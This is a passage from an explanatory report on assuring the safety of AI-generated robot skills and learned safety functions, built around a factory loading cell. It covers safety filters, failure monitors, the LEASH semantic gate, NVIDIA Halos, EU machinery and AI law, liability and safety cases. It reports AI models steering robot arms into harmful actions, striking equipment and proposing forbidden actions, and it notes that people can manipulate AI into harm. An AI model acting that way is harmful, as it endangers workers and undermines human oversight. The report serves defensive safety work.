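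Researchers have added such filters to VLAs without retraining the models. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) raised the collision avoidance rate of the VLA π0.5 from 23.1 to 91.2 percent on simulated tasks, and also raised task success. Its guarantee assumes that the perception system never underestimates an obstacle's size and that a held object doesn't move in the gripper. The second assumption would fail if an oily part slipped.

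Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. The safety filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reduced the share of simulated runs with a collision from 65.62 to 27.27 percent. In physical trials, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm, and if it finds no safe command, the robot carries out the skill's original one. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction as a measured result, not a guarantee.

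The filter also treats the hazard as something the arm must never touch. That is appropriate for the worker, but the loading skill has to touch the tray and the fixture.

### Learned failure detectors

A protective system can also try to detect when a skill is failing. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that scores how much a run differs from successful ones, based on the observations and actions so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but interrupts more good runs.

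*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports this trade-off for a detector tested on 2,772 recorded runs, of which 135 failed. At one threshold, it caught 80 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of successful runs. At a lower threshold, it caught 96 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 6.1 percent of successful runs. Because most runs succeeded, these rates amount to roughly 108 real alarms and 53 false ones at the higher threshold, and 130 real and 161 false at the lower one.

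Combining signals can make warnings more reliable. In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), one signal gave early but less accurate warnings and another was more accurate, but only the combination was reliable across tasks.

An accurate alarm is useful only if somebody or something can respond in time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the simulator's state throughout each run, then returning to those states and trying different responses. For one VLA, only 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which the policy was reasonably likely to succeed if it carried on. That rose to 34 when the robot could either carry on or use a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and backed away. With weakened versions of the same VLA, the script made recovery less likely.

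Stopping and restarting a run is worthwhile only if false alarms are rare. In the same paper's calculation, one reset counts as ten typical successful runs. This VLA failed in about 14 of every 100 runs, and a detector that stopped all 14 at once would save robot time equal to about 3.1 resets. Each needless stop would waste up to about 1.3 resets' worth, because the robot has to start the task again. About 2.4 needless stops among the 86 good runs, or 2.8 percent, would therefore cancel the saving. Across both VLAs and different alarm times, the break-even false alarm rate was only 2.0 to 3.3 percent, even for a detector that caught every failure instantly.

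Real detectors did worse. One that looked for a lack of progress caught 88 percent of this VLA's failures, but not until step 133 of 220 on average. It also raised false alarms on 7.3 percent of good runs, when only 1.0 percent was tolerable. On the two strong policies, no detector did clearly better than never intervening. One did in some tests of weaker policies, where there were more failures to catch.

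Every failure in this study was a simulated run that timed out, and the calculation left out injury and damage. If each failure also broke equipment worth ten resets, and an instant stop prevented the damage, the same formula would allow false alarms on more than half of the good runs. The 2 to 3 percent limit is therefore a guide for saving robot time and shouldn't be used to set how readily the arm stops for a person. A detector that misses one failure in five also cannot replace the scanner.

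### Checking the meaning of an action

Motion limits cannot prevent an arm from placing a phone in a bowl of water, because the path there may be free of collisions. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks what an action would do. General-purpose AI models controlled a robot arm, and a separate AI model scored safety at three points. It reviewed the instruction, then each proposed action, and then the scene again just before the gripper opened or poured. If it rejected a proposal at either of the last two checks, the controlling model had to choose another action or give up.

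The researchers ran 92 simulated tasks three times for each model. People judged every run and counted actions likely to cause harm, such as carrying a drink over a laptop, as harmful.

| Model controlling the arm | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
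| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

LEASH also gave the controlling model 13 written safety rules, which the models in the comparison did not receive, so some of the improvement may come from the rules rather than the gates. On tasks the robot should have refused, for instance, the first gate blocked about half of the unsafe instructions and the controlling model refused the rest.

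None of the 276 runs caused harm, but that could still happen if the true rate of harm were about 1 percent. The uncertainty is even larger because the tasks are variations on only 19 scenarios. The same team built both the benchmark and the safeguard.

The physical test was much smaller, with 13 runs per model and set-up. Four models caused no harm with LEASH, but with so few runs, each model's true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 21 percent. Each safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, all except moving a cleaver past a person's hand and placing a knife near one. A robot this cautious about hands would often stop working in the loading cell, where a worker regularly reaches for the tray.

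The last gate would check the release of a part over the fixture, but it wouldn't detect a finger that entered the gripper as it closed. The gates also can't correct clumsy movement. With LEASH, Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 5 of 13 physical runs, partly because its motion was unstable. LEASH would therefore have to supplement the limits on speed, force and space.

### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

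NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026 as a set of computers, software and inspection services for robots that work near people. The parts had different status at launch:

| Part | Purpose | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|
| IGX Thor | A computer with an isolated section for safety software | NVIDIA rates the section as "capable" of SIL 3, a reliability grade comparable to PL e. This doesn't certify a robot that uses it |
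| Halos Core | An operating system for safety software | NVIDIA describes it as certified to automotive standards. The robot versions were in early access |
| Outside-In Safety Blueprint | Software that adjusts robots using cameras around the building | Open source and in early access |
| Trailer-loading example | A self-driving forklift that uses the blueprint | TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, had inspected the safety concept |
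| Inspection Lab | Checks that companies have integrated the parts correctly | Accredited to inspect. Outside agencies issue the final certificates |

The Robot Report's *FORT and NVIDIA launch AI-driven Outside-In Safety blueprint* (2026) calls the combination of the blueprint and FORT Robotics' software "safety-certifiable", which means that it could be certified, but not necessarily that it has been.

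Agility Robotics, the first company to adopt parts of Halos, is adding IGX Thor and Halos Core to the system that detects people around its humanoid robot, Digit. Digit already works at sites run by customers including Amazon and Toyota, according to Quartz, but the new system still had to go through the Inspection Lab and then obtain third-party certification. A certified computer could still run a detector that fails to recognise a worker in an unusual position, so the final certificate has to cover the whole detection function.

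In the forklift example, onboard sensors often mistake the trailer's walls or cargo for obstacles, which slows the forklift to a crawl. When the building's cameras show that the loading area is empty and the forklift is inside the trailer, the Halos software temporarily mutes the onboard safety system. It switches that system back on if a worker enters or the camera images deteriorate. This saves time, but if the cameras missed a worker, the forklift's own protection would stay off.

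### Does a safe envelope make the skill's origin irrelevant?

Engineers use the term "safe envelope" for the set of states and movements that the protective system permits. If the protective system works, then for some hazards it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the skill. For example, the scanner will stop the arm in front of the worker either way.

But the arm can stay within every limit on speed, force and space and still cause harm:

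- The gripper opens too early and drops a hot part on the worker's foot.
- The arm slowly loads the wrong part, and the cutting tool in the next machine strikes it and throws off fragments.
- The arm stands still while the skill tells the clamp to close on a hand.

The integrator can address these hazards with a cover below the arm's path, a scale that checks each part, and a locked gate in front of the clamp, but someone has to anticipate each hazard first. In a twenty-line program, an engineer can find every line that opens the gripper. A learned policy might open the gripper anywhere along the path, so the cover has to extend along the whole path.

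The skill's origin can also affect how often the worker relies on the protective system. Li and colleagues cite a study of ROSClaw, which checks a robot's actions against a safety envelope before the robot carries them out. In that study, some AI models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others. Suppose a hidden fault disables the monitored stop, and a weekly test would reveal it. If a skill needs the stop once a month, the test will probably find the fault first, but if the skill needs it once an hour, the worker will almost certainly need the stop before the test takes place.

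People can also deliberately manipulate an AI system into harmful actions, so the limits must not depend on its willingness to refuse.

### When stopping is dangerous

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping partway through a movement can create its own risk. Suppose the arm is lowering the half-kilogram part at 1.0 metres a second when the worker steps forward. Braking at 3.3 metres per second squared needs as much grip as the full-speed lift described earlier, so if the part is slightly oily, stopping makes the arm drop it.

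Braking at 2.0 metres per second squared would require 5.9 newtons, just within the 6 newtons the grip can support. But the arm would take longer to stop, so the protective distance would rise from 1.04 to 1.46 metres. A stronger grip might be better if the part can withstand it.

The safest response therefore depends on what the robot is doing. For the loading cell, the integrator might plan these:

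| When the stop occurs | Danger | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper is holding a part | The gripper opens when it loses power | Use a gripper that stays closed without power |
| The arm is pressing a hand against the fixture | A standstill keeps the hand trapped | Back away slightly, then stop |
| The clamp has only partly closed on a part | The part falls if the gripper lets go | Keep the gripper closed until the clamp is fully open or shut |
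| The arm is carrying a hot part | Somebody approaches to remove it by hand | Put it on a heatproof tray if the path is clear |

A humanoid that balances on two legs is a bigger problem, because it can fall if its motors lose power. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres releases about 530 joules, more than a hundred times as much as a half-kilogram part falling one metre. To avoid falling, the robot may need to keep balancing while it crouches or moves to a support. If a learned policy controls its balance, the emergency response relies on the kind of component the protective system is meant to guard against.

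Gill-Lakhowal recommends approving such responses in advance, then testing them by randomly withdrawing the robot's permission to act and comparing its behaviour with the plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. In the loading cell, they could run these tests with the guards closed and a dummy hand in the fixture.

### Reported damage and injuries

The incidents researchers describe in these tests involved equipment. In physical trials by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit the robot's wrist camera. The team dropped GPT-6 Luna from the main physical tests to protect the robot and its operators. In simulation, GPT-6 Luna's arm had also collided with people.

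These accounts provide little evidence about the risk of injury in a factory. The team used silicone knives, imitation liquids and a mannequin, so mistakes that might have injured a worker hurt no one. To link a factory injury to a generated skill, an investigator would need to know which version was running, how it was produced, what commands it sent before the accident, and whether any protective function was muted or had failed.

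## What do safety standards and laws require?

Some of those facts will have been recorded only if the law required it. The law also determines who has to assess a skill and who pays if it injures someone. Safety standards supply much of the technical detail. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but even voluntary standards can have legal effect. In the European Union, if a machine meets a harmonised standard (one the EU has listed in its Official Journal), authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

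### ISO 10218: the robot and the cell

ISO published the current editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers and covers safe design, risk reduction and the information supplied with the robot, according to ISO (2025). In the loading cell, the maker provides functions such as the monitored standstill, and the stopping times and distances the integrator needs to calculate the 1.04-metre protective distance. Part 2 covers the integrator's work, from integration and commissioning to maintenance and decommissioning.

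The 2025 editions state many requirements that the 2011 editions only implied. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* gives the example of a safety factor for lifting and moving loads. Robot makers already allowed for this, because their robots wouldn't have worked otherwise. But software can check a generated skill against a limit only if the limit is written down. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025) reports that the revision also covers cybersecurity, which matters if new skills reach the robot over a network.

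Part 2 counts the task program as part of the installation, regardless of who or what wrote it, so an integrator can treat a short, readable generated program much like a handwritten one.

A learned policy is harder to fit into this framework. The risk assessment needs a description of the arm's possible motions, and engineers have not agreed on how to obtain one from a VLA. They also have not agreed on how many trials would make up for not having one.

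The reliability grades are also a problem if a neural network performs a safety function. The calculation behind PL d relies heavily on how often components fail, such as how often a relay sticks. A network can mistake a gloved hand for a metal part even when its hardware works perfectly, and the failure rates wouldn't reflect that error.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) addressed this problem in TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024. It offers guidance and sets no requirements. It groups uses of AI by their relation to a safety function, as in these examples from the loading cell:

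| Usage level | Relation to the safety function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI is part of it | A neural network decides from camera images whether the worker is near |
| B | AI helps engineers develop it | A coding agent drafts the code that monitors the standstill |
| C | AI is outside it but can affect it | A loading skill often swings towards the worker, so the arm needs the protective stop more often |
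| D | AI is outside it and cannot affect it | An AI system counts loaded parts for a stock report |

Most generated loading skills would be at level C.

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A small network that software can verify, such as FEARL's safety module, might qualify for Class II. A large VLA that decided on its own whether the clamp could close would probably be in Class III.

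ISO and IEC have been turning this guidance into requirements in TS 22440, a three-part technical specification. It was still a draft in 2025, as was ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Drafts can change before publication, and a company that follows one cannot yet claim to meet the finished standard.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the directive before then can stay on sale.

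Like ISO 10218-1, the Regulation treats a robot arm on its own as partly completed machinery. An integrator that builds the arm into a loading cell and sells the cell under its own name is the cell's manufacturer. The manufacturer must assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, declare that the cell meets the legal requirements and attach the CE mark. It must keep the documentation for at least 10 years. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer.

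A cell already counts as machinery if it lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw. An integrator therefore can't avoid these duties by delivering the cell without a loading skill and leaving the customer to generate one.

Several of the Machinery Regulation's requirements apply directly to generated skills. A machine's control system must not let a workpiece fall, so an oily part that slips from the gripper can be a legal problem. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning. If the coding agent could widen the arm's permitted workspace, the integrator would struggle to meet this requirement.

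Additional rules cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. *Mähroboter*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, gives the example of a robot lawnmower that learns as it works but must not start mowing the pavement.

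The record-keeping rules are narrower than an accident investigator might want. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If it is self-evolving and its safety functions run on software, it must also keep data on safety decisions for one year. Both records are only for showing an authority that the machine meets the requirements. A loading skill is not safety software, so the five-year rule may not cover it. A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software but sets no retention period. The factory should therefore keep its own record of which skill ran and when.

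Authorities can also request a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language so that people can understand it. A generated Python program fits this definition, but a VLA's weights do not. For a VLA, an inspector would have to rely on other documentation, such as the training method and test results.

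### When an outside assessor is required

For most machines, including an ordinary robot cell, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which a third party must take part. Two of them involve safety functions that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, one covering safety components sold separately and the other covering systems built into a machine.

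The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. It can examine the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. It can instead audit the manufacturer's whole quality system or inspect each machine. For a learned safety system built into the loading cell, the requirement covers only that system.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which matters because most machine-learning models stop changing once they are deployed (Intertek, 2025). On a narrow reading, a person detector with fixed weights would not be self-evolving. Intertek favours a broader reading, in which such a model may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. That reading may be right, but Intertek would benefit from it because it sells certification services.

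Parts of the legal text support the narrow reading, such as the references to a machine's "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The European Commission's guide could settle the question, but according to IBF Solutions, only draft chapters are available and they may still change.

A person detector sold separately falls into another category on the Regulation's list, protective devices designed to detect people. Its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standards exist for a learned detector, it needs an outside assessment even if it is not self-evolving.

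The definition of "self-evolving" matters more if the factory builds its own detector into the loading cell. A notified body would have to assess a self-evolving detector. The factory could cover any other detector in its own assessment of the cell, although failing to detect a hand would have the same consequences in either case.

### Who is responsible for a skill generated on site?

Suppose the integrator delivers the loading cell in February 2027, and six months later the factory uses a coding agent to generate a new loading skill. Whether this creates new legal duties depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made after the machine goes on the market or into service is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

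- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A software change alone can be a substantial modification. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. The table shows how the conditions might apply to four possible changes. These are interpretations, because authorities and courts have not yet applied the new rules to generated skills.

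| Change on site | Substantial modification? | Who is the manufacturer? | New legal assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill loads a new part within the size, weight and speed limits the integrator allowed | No, because the integrator foresaw it | The integrator | No |
| The skill moves the arm at 1.5 metres a second, and the cell needs a second scanner connected to the safety controller | Yes, if the integrator had not planned for that speed | The factory, for the affected machinery | Yes, but the factory can usually do it itself |
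| The skill carries heavier parts that could fall on a worker, and a fixed cover is enough protection | Probably not, because the cover needs no change to the safety control system | The integrator | Probably not, although there is a new hazard |
| A neural network replaces the scanner that detects the worker | Probably, if it increases the risk and requires changes to the safety system | The factory | Yes, with a notified body if the network is self-evolving |

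For the faster arm, the protective distance rises from 1.04 to 1.52 metres. The legal test depends on what the change requires, so a factory cannot avoid responsibility by leaving out the second scanner. But if the existing scanner could cover the larger area with new settings, the factory could argue that it did not need a new protective device. A sensible factory would ask the integrator before relying on that argument.

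As the falling part shows, a new skill can introduce a serious hazard without making anyone a new manufacturer under the definition. But EU rules on work equipment still require the factory, as an employer, to provide equipment that is safe for the job and to have it inspected after modifications that could make it dangerous. A skill may therefore still need to be checked even if it doesn't need a new CE assessment.

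An AI system cannot be the manufacturer, because the Regulation assigns these duties to a "natural or legal person". If the factory's engineer generates and installs the skill, the factory carries out the modification. If an outside vendor monitors the robot remotely and installs revised skills, the vendor may be the one carrying it out. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* notes that roles along the value chain are often unclear and that a company can take on new legal duties by fine-tuning or integrating someone else's model. The factory and the vendor should agree in writing on who approves each version and who decides whether a change is substantial.

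The integrator can reduce uncertainty by planning for new skills. Its instructions could permit any generated program that loads dry parts of up to half a kilogram, moves the arm at no more than 1.0 metres a second and stays inside a marked workspace. However, the integrator has to assess everything it permits. If it permitted "any part the customer chooses", the factory would not have to ask about each skill, but the integrator could not assess the hot, sharp or oily parts the customer might choose.

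### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, resist automation bias, disregard its output and stop it safely. Nobody could review every decision made by a camera system that detects the worker, because it has only a tenth of a second to react. Oversight would have to consist of measures such as reviewing missed detections, testing the detector regularly and taking it out of service.

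Under the EU AI Act's original rule for products, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo third-party assessment. A self-evolving person detector meets both conditions, but a loading skill in an ordinary cell normally isn't high-risk because third-party assessment isn't required.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a part of the EU's AI Act where most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

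| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment and managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Its high-risk duties for products such as medical devices and lifts. The new machinery requirements have to apply by this date |

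The EU said it moved machinery to avoid overlap between the two laws. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, gives examples of devices that could previously have fallen under both, including a vision system that detects people.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that machinery has lost clear rules on matters such as data quality and cybersecurity, and that nobody knows exactly what will replace them. Manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

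Their concern about the content of the new rules is reasonable. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must reflect in those rules, including the provider's human-oversight duty, record-keeping, quality management and serious-incident reporting. The list omits Article 26, which requires the company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent people. Unless the Commission or another law fills that gap, a manufacturer may have to provide a way to oversee the detector, but the factory may have no duty under the AI Act to use it well.

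The delay is shorter than the "two-year limbo" the unions describe. The Act's high-risk duties for machinery were due to apply from August 2027, so the Omnibus postpones them by a year, as it does for other products. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving systems will also apply for most of that period. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, and companies shouldn't assume another extension.

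The Omnibus also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the accompanying explanation, systems intended only for functions such as automation or convenience do not have a safety purpose. A loading skill automates a task, but it could still endanger the worker by dropping a hot part. Developers may therefore disagree about which half of the definition determines whether the skill is a safety component.

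A factory that uses a coding agent has a lighter duty under the AI Act. It has to help its staff learn how to use AI, taking into account their training and the people the system affects. It doesn't have to guarantee that the staff reach any particular level.

### Who pays for an injury?

Mondaq reports that the EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software and AI as products, and that member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

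Suppose a generated skill opens the gripper too early and a hot part burns a worker. She could claim against the integrator if the cell was defective, or against a software supplier if its program was defective. The factory could be liable as a manufacturer if it had made a substantial modification outside the integrator's control, but in many countries workers' compensation rules limit claims against an employer.

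A skill generated on site makes it harder to identify the defective product. The AI vendor supplied a system that writes skills, while the factory supplied the instruction and approved the result. The worker has a plausible case against the vendor if its system misread a clear drawing, but a much weaker one if the factory gave it the wrong drawing. Courts have not yet had a chance to settle how the directive applies to such cases.

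Good records can help either side. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the worker shows is likely but that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. A factory that cannot identify which version ran would have trouble showing that its own changes were not to blame.

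### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of CE marking for robots. OSHA enforces employers' duties rather than approving robots before factories use them. It has no regulation specifically for industrial robots, so it relies on general rules about machine guarding and cutting off power during maintenance. It can also use the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

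R15.06, the US national robot standard, adopts ISO 10218. *Updated ISO 10218* (RoboticsTomorrow, February 2025) reported that a new edition of R15.06 based on the 2025 ISO text was due within months. Following R15.06 is generally voluntary, but OSHA can cite such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

If the loading cell were in Ohio, the factory would be responsible for the worker's safety whether or not the new skill counted as a substantial modification. It should repeat the risk assessment after any change that affects safety. Nobody would need to decide who had become the manufacturer for regulatory purposes, although that question could still come up in a lawsuit. The factory would have no general duty to send a learned safety function to an outside assessor, even if the network alone controlled when the arm stopped.

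China's nearest equivalents to ISO 10218 are GB 11291.1 and GB 11291.2, mandatory national standards issued in 2011 and 2013 and based on earlier ISO editions. They cover the robot and the finished system but were written long before AI systems could generate skills. More broadly, China's Work Safety Law requires a company that adopts new technology or equipment to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train its workers. A Chinese factory would therefore have to understand the risks of a new loading skill before using it, but the law doesn't specify how to test a learned policy.

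### Is outside assessment worth the cost and delay?

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), European industry groups asked that outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions not become compulsory until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had settled the subject. They warned that companies and authorities might interpret the new rules differently. Even if the Commission had settled the subject by the end of 2026, the requirement would have started nearly two years late. The ETUC, a confederation of European trade unions, opposed the request. The Omnibus left both the start date and the outside assessment in place.

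Industry's more detailed complaints about cost are about cybersecurity. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warns of major cost increases and a disproportionate burden on small manufacturers, partly because the relevant standards will arrive late. AI assessments could face similar problems, but the statement provides no evidence of their cost.

The cost per machine would depend mostly on how many identical machines share an assessment. Suppose a notified body charges 40,000 euros and takes four months to assess a person detector. A supplier that sells 2,000 identical detectors would spend 20 euros on each. A factory that built a single detector for its own loading cell would pay the full amount. If the factory retrained the detector every month and each version needed a new assessment, three newer versions would be waiting before it received a decision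 on the first.

A lack of standards and guidance is another reason to involve an outside assessor. The Machinery Regulation allows the Commission to add a high-risk category to the list of those requiring outside assessment if harmonised standards are lacking or existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Without a settled method, a manufacturer under pressure to deliver can more easily choose a test that its product will pass. An independent assessor might also notice an error that the AI system made in both the detector and its tests.

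Like everyone else, though, the assessor couldn't wait for three million hours of operation or prove that a large neural network recognises every hand. Its certificate would be useful only if the assessor had tested the detector in conditions like the factory's and the factory used that version.

The objection about delay is weakest for generated loading skills, because the law rarely requires a notified body to assess them. It is stronger for learned safety functions, but errors in those functions could let the arm strike a worker. A small factory can avoid much of the expense by using AI to generate the loading skill and buying either a conventional scanner or a learned detector that a notified body has already assessed to protect the worker.

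## How is the evidence combined, and when must a skill be checked again?

A certificate for a scanner or a learned detector supports only one part of the decision about the loading cell. The integrator also has proofs about the program, results from simulation and the robot, review notes and stopping measurements. A safety case connects all this evidence. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

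### A safety case for the loading cell

The argument starts from a top claim, such as "This arm, running version 14 of the loading skill, can load dry parts of up to half a kilogram in this cell while a trained worker refills the tray, and the remaining risk to her is acceptable." The claim is narrow because the integrator would need evidence about every robot, part and factory to support a broader one, such as "the loading skill is safe".

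The integrator also has to define "acceptable" before collecting the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the system with an existing one, applying a standard, or asking experts and users who know the workplace. The integrator then divides the top claim into smaller claims that evidence can support:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the hazards in this cell | The risk assessment, and example runs that the worker has judged | The worker reaches no further over the fixture than she did during the assessment |
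| The skill meets the specification | A proof that it never commands more than 1.0 m/s, and 300 physical loads without a failure | Parts are dry and weigh at most half a kilogram |
| The digital twin predicts the robot well enough for the tests that rely on it | 50 paired trials | The 50 tray layouts represent normal production |
| The protective functions stop the arm in time | Stopping measurements and the calculation behind PL d | The brakes have not worn since the measurements |
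| The staff can do the jobs the argument gives them | Training records, and the share of hidden faults that reviewers found | No reviewer checks more than four new skills a day |

If the supplier starts delivering oily parts, the physical loads no longer support the claim about the skill, and the paired trials no longer support the claim about the twin. The stopping measurements still hold because oil on a part doesn't affect the brakes. The scanner would still keep the arm away from the worker, but a part could slip and fall on her foot. The integrator can work this out from the table and stop production until someone has retested the grip.

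Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, the integrator would learn nothing about worn brakes from simulating ten thousand more loads.

### Methods from the University of York

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in safety, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage has an argument template that engineers fill in with their own evidence. If a later stage exposes a problem, they revise the earlier ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian emergency brake and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

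Much of the work is turning a requirement on the whole system into one that engineers can test on a model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car has to identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

In the loading cell, the rule "the clamp must not close on a hand" might become a limit on the share of hands that a learned detector misses, with a separate limit for hands in dark gloves. The integrator could relax these limits if a locked gate already kept hands out, because AMLAS takes account of the protection that other components provide. If a person is the fallback, the integrator also has to allow for automation bias.

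AMLAS has two limits that matter for generated skills. It assumes that the requirements on the whole system are correct and leaves the proof of that to the wider safety case. It also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, especially classifiers, so it suits a hand detector better than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Hawkins and colleagues still expect their advice on requirements and data to help with reinforcement learning.

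The same team wrote SACE, a method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system. According to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, a safety case built with AMLAS fits into one built with SACE. For the loading cell, the SACE case would include the clamp, fixture, worker and scanner, while the AMLAS case would cover only the learned component.

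York also supported CSI:Cobot, a project on the safety of robots that work close to people. James Law, who worked on it, said in an interview with the University of York that the other groups he knew of understood robots and regulations but lacked expertise in safety assurance. York supplies that expertise and published the interview, so his comment is not independent evidence. If he is right, an integrator with good robot engineers may still need outside help to build the safety argument.

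The University of York's *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots (CSI:Cobot)* lists publications on a modular digital twin for safety assurance and a method for analysing robot safety by situation coverage. Situation coverage is the share of possible situations that have been tested. Suppose the worker can be away, at the tray or leaning over the fixture, the arm can be picking, carrying, placing or returning, and the part can be dry or oily. That makes 24 situations. A thousand simulated loads with no worker in the twin can cover at most 8 of them, while 24 well-chosen runs could cover them all. A safety case should therefore state which situations were tested as well as how many tests were run.

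### How much is a second check worth?

Suppose a factory receives 1,000 new skills a year, of which 50 are faulty. Simulation misses 10 percent of the faulty skills, and so does a human reviewer. The expected number of faulty skills that the factory releases is:

faulty skills × share that simulation misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

If the two checks miss faults independently, 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 faulty skills get through each year, or one every two years. But if the reviewer judges each skill only by watching the same simulation, she may miss every fault it doesn't show. Then 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 faulty skills would get through each year, the same as with no review.

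The overlap arises because checks usually miss particular kinds of fault rather than a random tenth of all faults. If five of the 50 faulty skills drop oily parts and the twin doesn't simulate oil, those five will pass the check in the twin.

A factory that hides known faults to test its reviewers can use the same faults to estimate the overlap. Suppose simulation misses 10 of 100 hidden faults, and the reviewer misses 4 of those 10. The estimate is then two faulty skills a year. But ten faults are a small sample, so the share that the reviewer misses could plausibly be from 17 to 69 percent, which would mean roughly 0.8 to 3.4 faulty skills a year.

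To reduce the overlap, engineers can use separate AI models to propose actions and to assess their safety. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Improves the Robot?* that a single model's errors can affect both tasks. Engineers can also test with data that nobody used to build the skill, or have a reviewer write down what she expects, based on the drawing, before she watches the simulation.

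Physical measurements usually help most. If five faulty skills a year get past both checks, and a test with twenty loads of real, oily parts exposes 80 percent of them, one faulty skill a year would still get through.

### When AI drafts the safety assessment

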